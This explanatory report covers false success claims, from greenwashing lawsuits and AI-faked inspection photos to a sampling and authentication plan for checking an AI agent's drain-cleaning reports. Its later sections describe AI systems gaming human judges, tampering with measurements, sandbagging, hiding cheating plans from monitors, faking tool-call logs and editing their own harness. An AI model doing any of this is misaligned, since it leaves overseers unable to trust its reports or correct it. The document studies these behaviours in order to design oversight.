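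The cases provide some evidence against it. Kohl's kept advertising bamboo for years after a letter that threatened penalties, so at least one large company was not easily frightened into silence. Vanguard corrected its description in 2021 and saw no material increase in withdrawals. The firm argued that the misleading claims had therefore not mattered much to investors, but the judge disagreed because people have other reasons, such as tax, to stay in a fund they already own. For the same reason, the figures don't prove that a firm loses no business by being honest. A better test would be whether the accurate description attracted fewer new investors.

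False claims can also discourage honest companies from speaking, because a company has little to gain from reporting an expensive improvement if customers don't believe any company's claims. The judge in the Clorox case noted that false claims put competitors with genuine environmental benefits at a disadvantage and weaken consumers' trust in all environmental claims.

The effect of the rules probably depends largely on whether they leave a safe way to make a modest claim. "Made with plastic collected near the coast" would have been accurate on Clorox's bags, though it might have sold fewer of them. Similarly, if the drain agent is penalised for false success reports but its form offers only "done" or "out of reach", it may mark too many drains as out of reach.

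### False claims that nobody finds

These cases don't show how many false claims went undetected. Of the 78 companies that received the FTC's letters in 2010, at least ten later settled cases over bamboo labels: four in 2013, four in 2015, and Kohl's and Walmart in 2022. The others may have corrected their labels, or the FTC may not have looked closely enough at their products.

After finding the error in its bond fund, Vanguard reviewed its other screened funds and discovered that the description of one was wrong about tobacco. Nobody outside the firm appears to have raised that problem first, so it might have gone unnoticed if the first error had not prompted a review.

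To estimate how common false claims are, researchers have to choose claims without knowing in advance which ones are suspicious. A 2020 study for the European Commission examined 150 environmental claims about a range of products and judged just over half of them vague, misleading or unfounded, far more than one would expect from the number of prosecutions. But many vague claims aren't false, and the researchers mostly assessed the claims and the information offered with them, so they would have accepted a precise claim backed by invented records.

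## Tampered sensors, fabricated photographs and a checking plan for an agent

People wrote the misleading adverts for bonds, bin bags and flights, but in 2017 a robot hand produced a misleading picture that nobody had planned. OpenAI and DeepMind were testing a way to train machines on human judgement instead of a written formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a person watches two short clips of the machine and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. Software works out a reward that would explain the choices so far, the machine practises to earn more of it, and the person judges new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, made in less than an hour.

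Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The judges saw only the video, so they approved the trick as they would a real grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. A second camera at the side would probably have worked too.

DeepMind (2017) describes a different failure, which appeared when people stopped giving feedback early in training. As the agent kept exploring, the software had to estimate rewards for situations that nobody had judged, and its estimates were sometimes too high. One game-playing agent learned to hit the ball back and forth rather than win a point. A city that inspected drains only for the first two weeks and then trained its agent on the results would run a similar risk.

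### Telling a real success from a faked one

White lines help when a person can see the problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) addresses cases where the overseer can't tell which results to believe. It introduces four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success even though the outcome never happened.

The simplest set consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the vault's contents, and then three readings test for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. A robber can take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, and other lines of code fake the shine and name readings.

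| Case | Shine | Hardness | Name | Diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fake positive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Botched tampering | yes | no | yes | no |
| Plain theft | no | no | no | no |

A detector has to separate the first two rows, which have identical readings. It learns from two kinds of data. In the trusted data, the programs are simple enough that the readings always match the truth. The untrusted data is larger and harder, and its positives aren't labeled as real or fake. The diamond set had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% were real positives.

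The researchers first trained a language model to predict the readings from the program, hoping this would require it to keep track of the diamond. They then tried four ways of extracting that knowledge. The scores use the same scale as those of Advani's AI judges, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

- Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 on the diamonds. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity and learns to tell trusted examples from those with contradictory readings, as in the third row.
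- Dirtiness probing scored 0.91. The probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the bet that fakes look stranger than real successes.
- Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89. The model learns the combined verdict from everything except the untrusted positives, so nobody teaches it to accept a fake.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the model's information about whether all the readings are positive. It also beat the simple baselines.

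Results elsewhere were worse. On stories about an AI that had to hit a profit target, the first method did best but was still far from perfect. On computer functions that passed their tests but might still be wrong, none of the four methods beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues also name as a limitation that nobody trained an AI to get past the detectors.

The best method depends on failed tampering leaving traces. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's plainer account, gives the example of a vault with two cameras. If an AI hacks only one, the footage from the two will conflict. For the drains, the useful examples would be those where the photograph shows a clear grate but the street gauge shows water backing up, and a crew that never made this kind of mistake would supply no such examples.

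### What later detectors achieved

By 2025 the idea had produced mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when one kind of name appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when another kind appeared. They then tested whether detectors could identify the faulty rule from the model's internal activity. The same method averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection mostly got harder when the researchers replaced two fixed names with 32, apparently because the earlier scores had come partly from recognising a name.

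Two papers look for more specific signals. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of gaming a score, then builds a classifier to detect the difference as the model writes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct from its prediction of whether the solution will score well. A drainage department would want this second distinction, to separate an agent's assessment of whether the pipe is clear from its prediction of whether the city will accept the photograph.

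*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from December 2025, describes a less encouraging test, a game in which human investigators had to find out which of five models deliberately underperformed. When they could not train the models, they classified only one correctly and suspected all three harmless ones. Probes for deception detected a model that the investigators had missed, but they also raised false alarms. Brief training on the test tasks brought out the hidden ability in every underperforming model, though some harmless models also improved.

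All of these methods need access to the inside of the model, which a city that rents an agent may not get. A more basic limit is that they can at best detect what the model has registered. If a crew sends the agent a convincing fake, the agent may have no trace of the truth about drain 614, and even a perfect probe would show that it believes its own report.

### Photographs that nobody took

Such fakes are now easy to make. In April 2026, The Jakarta Post's *East Jakarta officials under fire for using AI image in addressing complaint* (2026) reported on a resident who had complained through the city's app about illegally parked cars. A maintenance worker replied with an AI-generated image as proof that the problem was solved. The resident, who knew the street, posted about it online, and the governor ordered an inquiry (Suciati, 2026, *Pramono Orders Inspection Over AI-Manipulated Reports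 on JAKI App*). VOI's *Sudinhub Jaksel apologizes for manipulating photos of follow-up to JAKI complaints* describes another case in the city, discovered because the times on the photographs didn't match.

The two men in Gurugram who used AI-generated pictures and false positions were assistant sanitation inspectors, according to ThePrint's *Gurugram sanitation officer sacked for using AI images to ‘resolve’ issues*. They were supposed to supervise the cleaning. One had been altering photographs for some time before a complaint about a rubbish dump led officials to discover a fake. The other used an app that gives a phone a false GPS position.

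A landlord in Leeds used an AI-generated image to claim that his properties had smoke detectors, but council inspectors found out (OECD, *Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants*, 2026). Good Morning America reported on a father who asked Lyft for proof that his daughters had made a mess in a car. One daughter spotted an AI logo in the corner of the picture given as proof, which a more careful faker would have cropped out. In most of these cases, someone who knew the place or went there had reason to doubt the picture.

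Mumbai has tried to do without such a person for most of its drain cleaning. Contractors must upload footage of the site before, during and after the work, including the live location. Software compares the uploads with the truck's number plate and the weighbridge record, and rejects pictures in which a tarpaulin hides the load. Brihanmumbai Municipal Corporation's *Expression of Interest for Study, Development, Implementation, and Maintenance of AI/ML-enabled solutions*, a notice from November 2025, records more than 48,000 truck trips by October 2025, too many for anyone to review manually.

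ThePrint's *How Mumbai civic body is using AI to hold contractors accountable* reports that the software found 97 vehicles that had apparently loaded silt within the same 20 by 20 metres, because contractors had filmed in one place and uploaded from another. According to The Mainstream's *BMC Uses AI to Recover ₹13 Crore by Detecting Desilting Irregularities* (2025), some contractors defeated the location check by playing an old video on a second phone at the site and filming its screen. The new recording had the correct location and time, but the silt in it was old. These contractors were caught because the shadows and lighting didn't match.

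*BMC Saves ₹15 Crore Using AI To Monitor Stormwater Drain Desilting* (Bhujbal, 2026) reports that the system cost about 2.5 million rupees and saved around 150 million. The saving consists of payments that the city withheld, most often because a contractor had uploaded nothing, so it doesn't measure how much silt is left. Lokmat Times reports a review that found discrepancies in about 17,000 of more than 40,000 trips, with silt still in the drains in many instances. Nobody has published results from a random sample of drains whose videos the software accepted, which would show how well the system works.

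### What a signature, a location and a code can prove

Better authentication would stop some of these tricks. A camera can store a secret key in a protected chip. When it takes a picture, it uses the key to sign a short fingerprint of the image, time and position. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed.

The city can also release a random code during the visit, and the crew can write it on a board and hold the board up in the picture. If the code goes out at 10:00 and the finished picture reaches the city's server at 10:05, somebody put that picture together within those five minutes, whatever time the phone's clock shows.

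| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed capture | This camera produced the file, and nobody has edited it since | Whether the camera was pointing at a drain or at a screen |
| GPS position | The phone reported this place | Whether an app supplied the position, and which of two neighbouring drains is in the picture |
| Time of arrival at the city's server | The picture existed by then | How much older it is |
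| Code released during the visit | Someone completed the picture after the release | Whether they pasted the code into an old picture |
| Numbered tag fixed inside the drain | The picture shows that number | Whether someone moved or copied the tag |
| Signed sensor reading | This sensor sent this number | Whether someone rinsed the spot beneath it |

The code and the camera signature work better together. An image editor can paste a code into an old photograph in seconds, but the edited file will lack a valid camera signature. Someone could get a valid signature by filming an old video as it plays on a second phone, but that video won't contain today's code. A determined crew could still hold the board with the code in front of the screen. A short film that moves from the street sign to the board and down into the chamber would make that harder.

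The city has to issue the codes itself. If the drain agent issued them, it could send a crew all the week's codes on Monday morning. The city also has to control the signing keys, because an agent that held a key could sign any picture.

Even perfect authentication mostly supports the action claim that somebody was at a drain with a working phone. Suppose cleaning a drain costs $40, including $10 for travel. Authentication forces the crew to spend the $10, but they can still save the other $30 by photographing the grate and driving off. A genuine, signed and correctly dated photograph can show drain 612 instead of drain 614, or show drain 614 from an angle that hides the pipe. A missing signature proves very little, since phones break and batteries run out.

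### The plan for 2,000 drains

The city therefore still needs visits, and the earlier cases suggest how to arrange them. The plan below assumes the agent works for six weeks and then reports 1,960 drains as done.

1. Before the work starts, the city writes down what "done" means, for instance that a measured amount of water runs away through the pipe within a minute. It keeps its own copy of the list and adds ten entries for drains that it removed years ago.
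2. The agent files a report each week and can't change it afterwards. Its form has room for "no drain here" and "I don't know".
3. Only then does the city draw that week's visits at random, in a way that outsiders can check, such as a public lottery. Waiting for the end of the job would give leaves and rain six weeks to spoil the evidence.
4. Inspectors go within two days. The city chooses them and pays a flat fee, for the reasons seen in Gujarat, and they take no other work from the contractors or the operator.
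5. At each drain they open the grate, look inside and pour in the water.
6. If a drain fails, the city holds back payment for that crew's work that week, opens more of the crew's drains and has somebody clear the blocked one.

Including the ten removed drains takes almost no effort. If the agent reports that a crew cleaned one of them, we can tell without an inspection that the report is false. It may still be an honest mistake, because a crew that finds no drain at number 31 might clean the one at number 33, so a single such report is only a reason to look at the photographs.

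#### How many visits

To learn how often inspectors miss a blocked drain, the city sets aside 40 drains that aren't on the agent's list. Its own crew scoops out the top layer, a team with a pipe camera confirms that each pipe is still blocked, and the city adds the drains, unlabeled, to the inspectors' ordinary rounds. The crew clears them properly before the rain. If the inspectors notice 24 of the 40 by looking, the chance s that they notice a false claim is about 60%.

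If 5% of the agent's claims are false, each random visit has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance of exposing one. For a 95% chance of exposing at least one, the city needs

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives n = 99, compared with 59 for inspectors who miss nothing. Forty test drains give only a rough value of s. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 45% to 74%, and at 45% the city would need 132 visits.

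The water test improves the odds. If looking notices a share s₁ of the false claims and the water test a share s₂, and their misses are unrelated, then together they notice

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

With s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0.7, this comes to 88%, and 67 visits would be enough. But the two checks probably tend to miss the same pipes, since a pipe half full of silt can look fine and also drain a bucket of water. If looking adds nothing to the water test, s is 70% and the city needs 85 visits. Planning for 99 leaves some room for error.

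The water test is hard to justify on cost alone. A look costs $20 and a visit with both tests costs $35, so 99 looks cost $1,980 and 67 visits with both tests cost $2,345. The water test is worth paying for because crews adapt. Once they learn that inspectors only look into the chamber, they can clear every chamber and leave every pipe full, and s falls towards zero, as it did for the Volkswagens on the rollers.

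The same rounds include another 20 drains from outside the list that the camera team has confirmed are clean. If two of them have refilled by the time the inspectors arrive, the city knows that about one in ten clean drains may fail inspection through nobody's fault.

The city should also spread the visits over the crews. Suppose ten crews have 196 drains each, and one crew invents half of its work while the others are honest. That makes 98 false claims, or 5% of the total. Ten visits to that crew's drains would have a 97% chance of exposing it, even if the inspectors notice only 60% of the false claims they check.

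#### Reading the result

Finding one false claim costs much less than estimating how many there are. If inspectors who notice 60% of blocked drains find three in 99 visits, the best estimate is that 3 ÷ 99 ÷ 0.6, or about 5%, of all claims are false. But finding three is also consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or roughly 20 to 280 drains. A city that needs a more precise estimate, for instance to calculate a refund, has to pay for several hundred visits.

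It can add visits to suspicious drains, such as those whose photographs the agent never opened. These visits are a good way to find bad work, but they have to stay out of the estimate because suspicious drains are more likely to be blocked than drains in the city as a whole.

#### Flooding

To measure the effect on flooding, the city cleans drainage areas in an order drawn by lot and compares areas cleaned at different times. This could be practical in Mumbai, where Bhujbal reports that the city planned to do 80% of its drain cleaning before the 2026 monsoon, 10% during it and 10% afterwards. Some drains have to wait anyway, so a lottery could decide which.

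Suppose the 2,000 drains lie in 40 areas, each with a city-owned water gauge, and a storm floods 30% of the areas with uncleaned drains and 15% of the areas with clean ones. With 20 areas in each group, the city would need about six storms to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If cleaning were delayed in only eight areas, as in an 80/20 split, it would need about 11. One season may well have too few storms, especially since both figures are optimistic. They treat each storm in an area as an independent test, but a low-lying street tends to flood each time.

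The gauges also provide a second check on the drains. If they show water standing for hours in an area where the agent reports every drain as clear, that is a reason to send an inspector.

#### What it costs

The prices below are assumptions, chosen to show proportions. They leave out the cleaning of the 60 test drains, which needed it anyway.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random visits | 99 at $35 | $3,465 |
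| Drains in a known state | 60 at $115 (camera $80, visit $35) | $6,900 |
| Desk check of logs and photographs | 40 hours at $25 | $1,000 |
| Water gauges | 40 at $150 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $17,365 |

If cleaning costs $40 a drain, the whole job costs $80,000, and the full plan adds about 22%. That is a lot for a routine contract, but the city can keep the gauges and doesn't have to measure its inspectors again every year. The visits and the desk check alone cost $4,465, or under 6% of the cleaning cost. Inspecting all 1,960 drains at $35 each would cost $68,600, nearly as much as cleaning them.

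### Where an AI agent differs from a firm

Most of this plan would work equally well for a human contractor. The differences begin after the city catches a false report. A fine affects the agent only through its operator, so much depends on how the operator responds. The most obvious response is to train the agent on the cases that inspectors found.

That training may teach the agent to be honest, or it may teach it which false reports go undetected. If inspectors catch 60% of false claims, the agent has no reason to stop making the other 40%. There is some evidence for this worry. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, the model learned to leave the plans out and often kept cheating. *HackTrace* (2026), a detector of cheating in computer code, cites research on whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their internal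 activity.

The operator can guard against this by keeping one kind of evidence out of training. It could train the agent only on what inspectors saw in the chambers and save the water test for measuring the result. If the agent stops failing chamber inspections but still fails water tests, it has learned to do work that only looks right to inspectors. The city would have to hold the water results itself, because an operator under pressure would be tempted to train on them too.

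Copies of a model also share blind spots. In an earlier example, the agent opened all 1,960 sets of photographs, 98 of which were fake, and accepted 49 of the fakes. A second checker with the same skill but unrelated weaknesses would catch about half of those 49. A copy of the same model, looking at the same pictures, might accept nearly all of them. Two human inspectors can share a prejudice too, but their eyesight usually differs. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope, because different language models often make the same mistakes and AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, according to studies from 2025.

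The similarity also helps the city, as it did with the Jettas. If one copy accepts a film of a phone screen as a film of a drain, the others probably will too.

An agent can also leave a far more complete record than a firm. If software outside the agent's control writes its log, the log can show which photographs the agent looked at for every drain and for how long, which no contractor can show for its clerk. Without that safeguard, the record may be faked, like the tool calls that METR found. The danger grows when agents are allowed to rewrite the software that surrounds their own model. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such changes carry over from one round to the next, so a tampered check can persist and build up with others long after the job that prompted it.

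Finally, the city can test an agent in a way no firm would accept, by giving it the same 200 sets of photographs a hundred times and changing one detail each time, to see whether a tight deadline or a missing "I don't know" box produces more false reports. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests agents on ten kinds of task, found that current agents often cheat and that the results depend on how the task is framed, which tools the agent may use and how the grader behaves. A city that tests its agent with tidy sample forms may therefore learn little about how it reports on real ones.

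The agent may also recognise the test. In 2025, researchers found that leading models could tell evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, adds that a loophole spoils a test whether or not the model meant to exploit it, because the test no longer measures what its designers think. The best tests probably use real work. The city can add drains in a known state to the agent's weekly list, with the usual crews and photographs, so that a test drain looks like any other until the inspector's result comes back.
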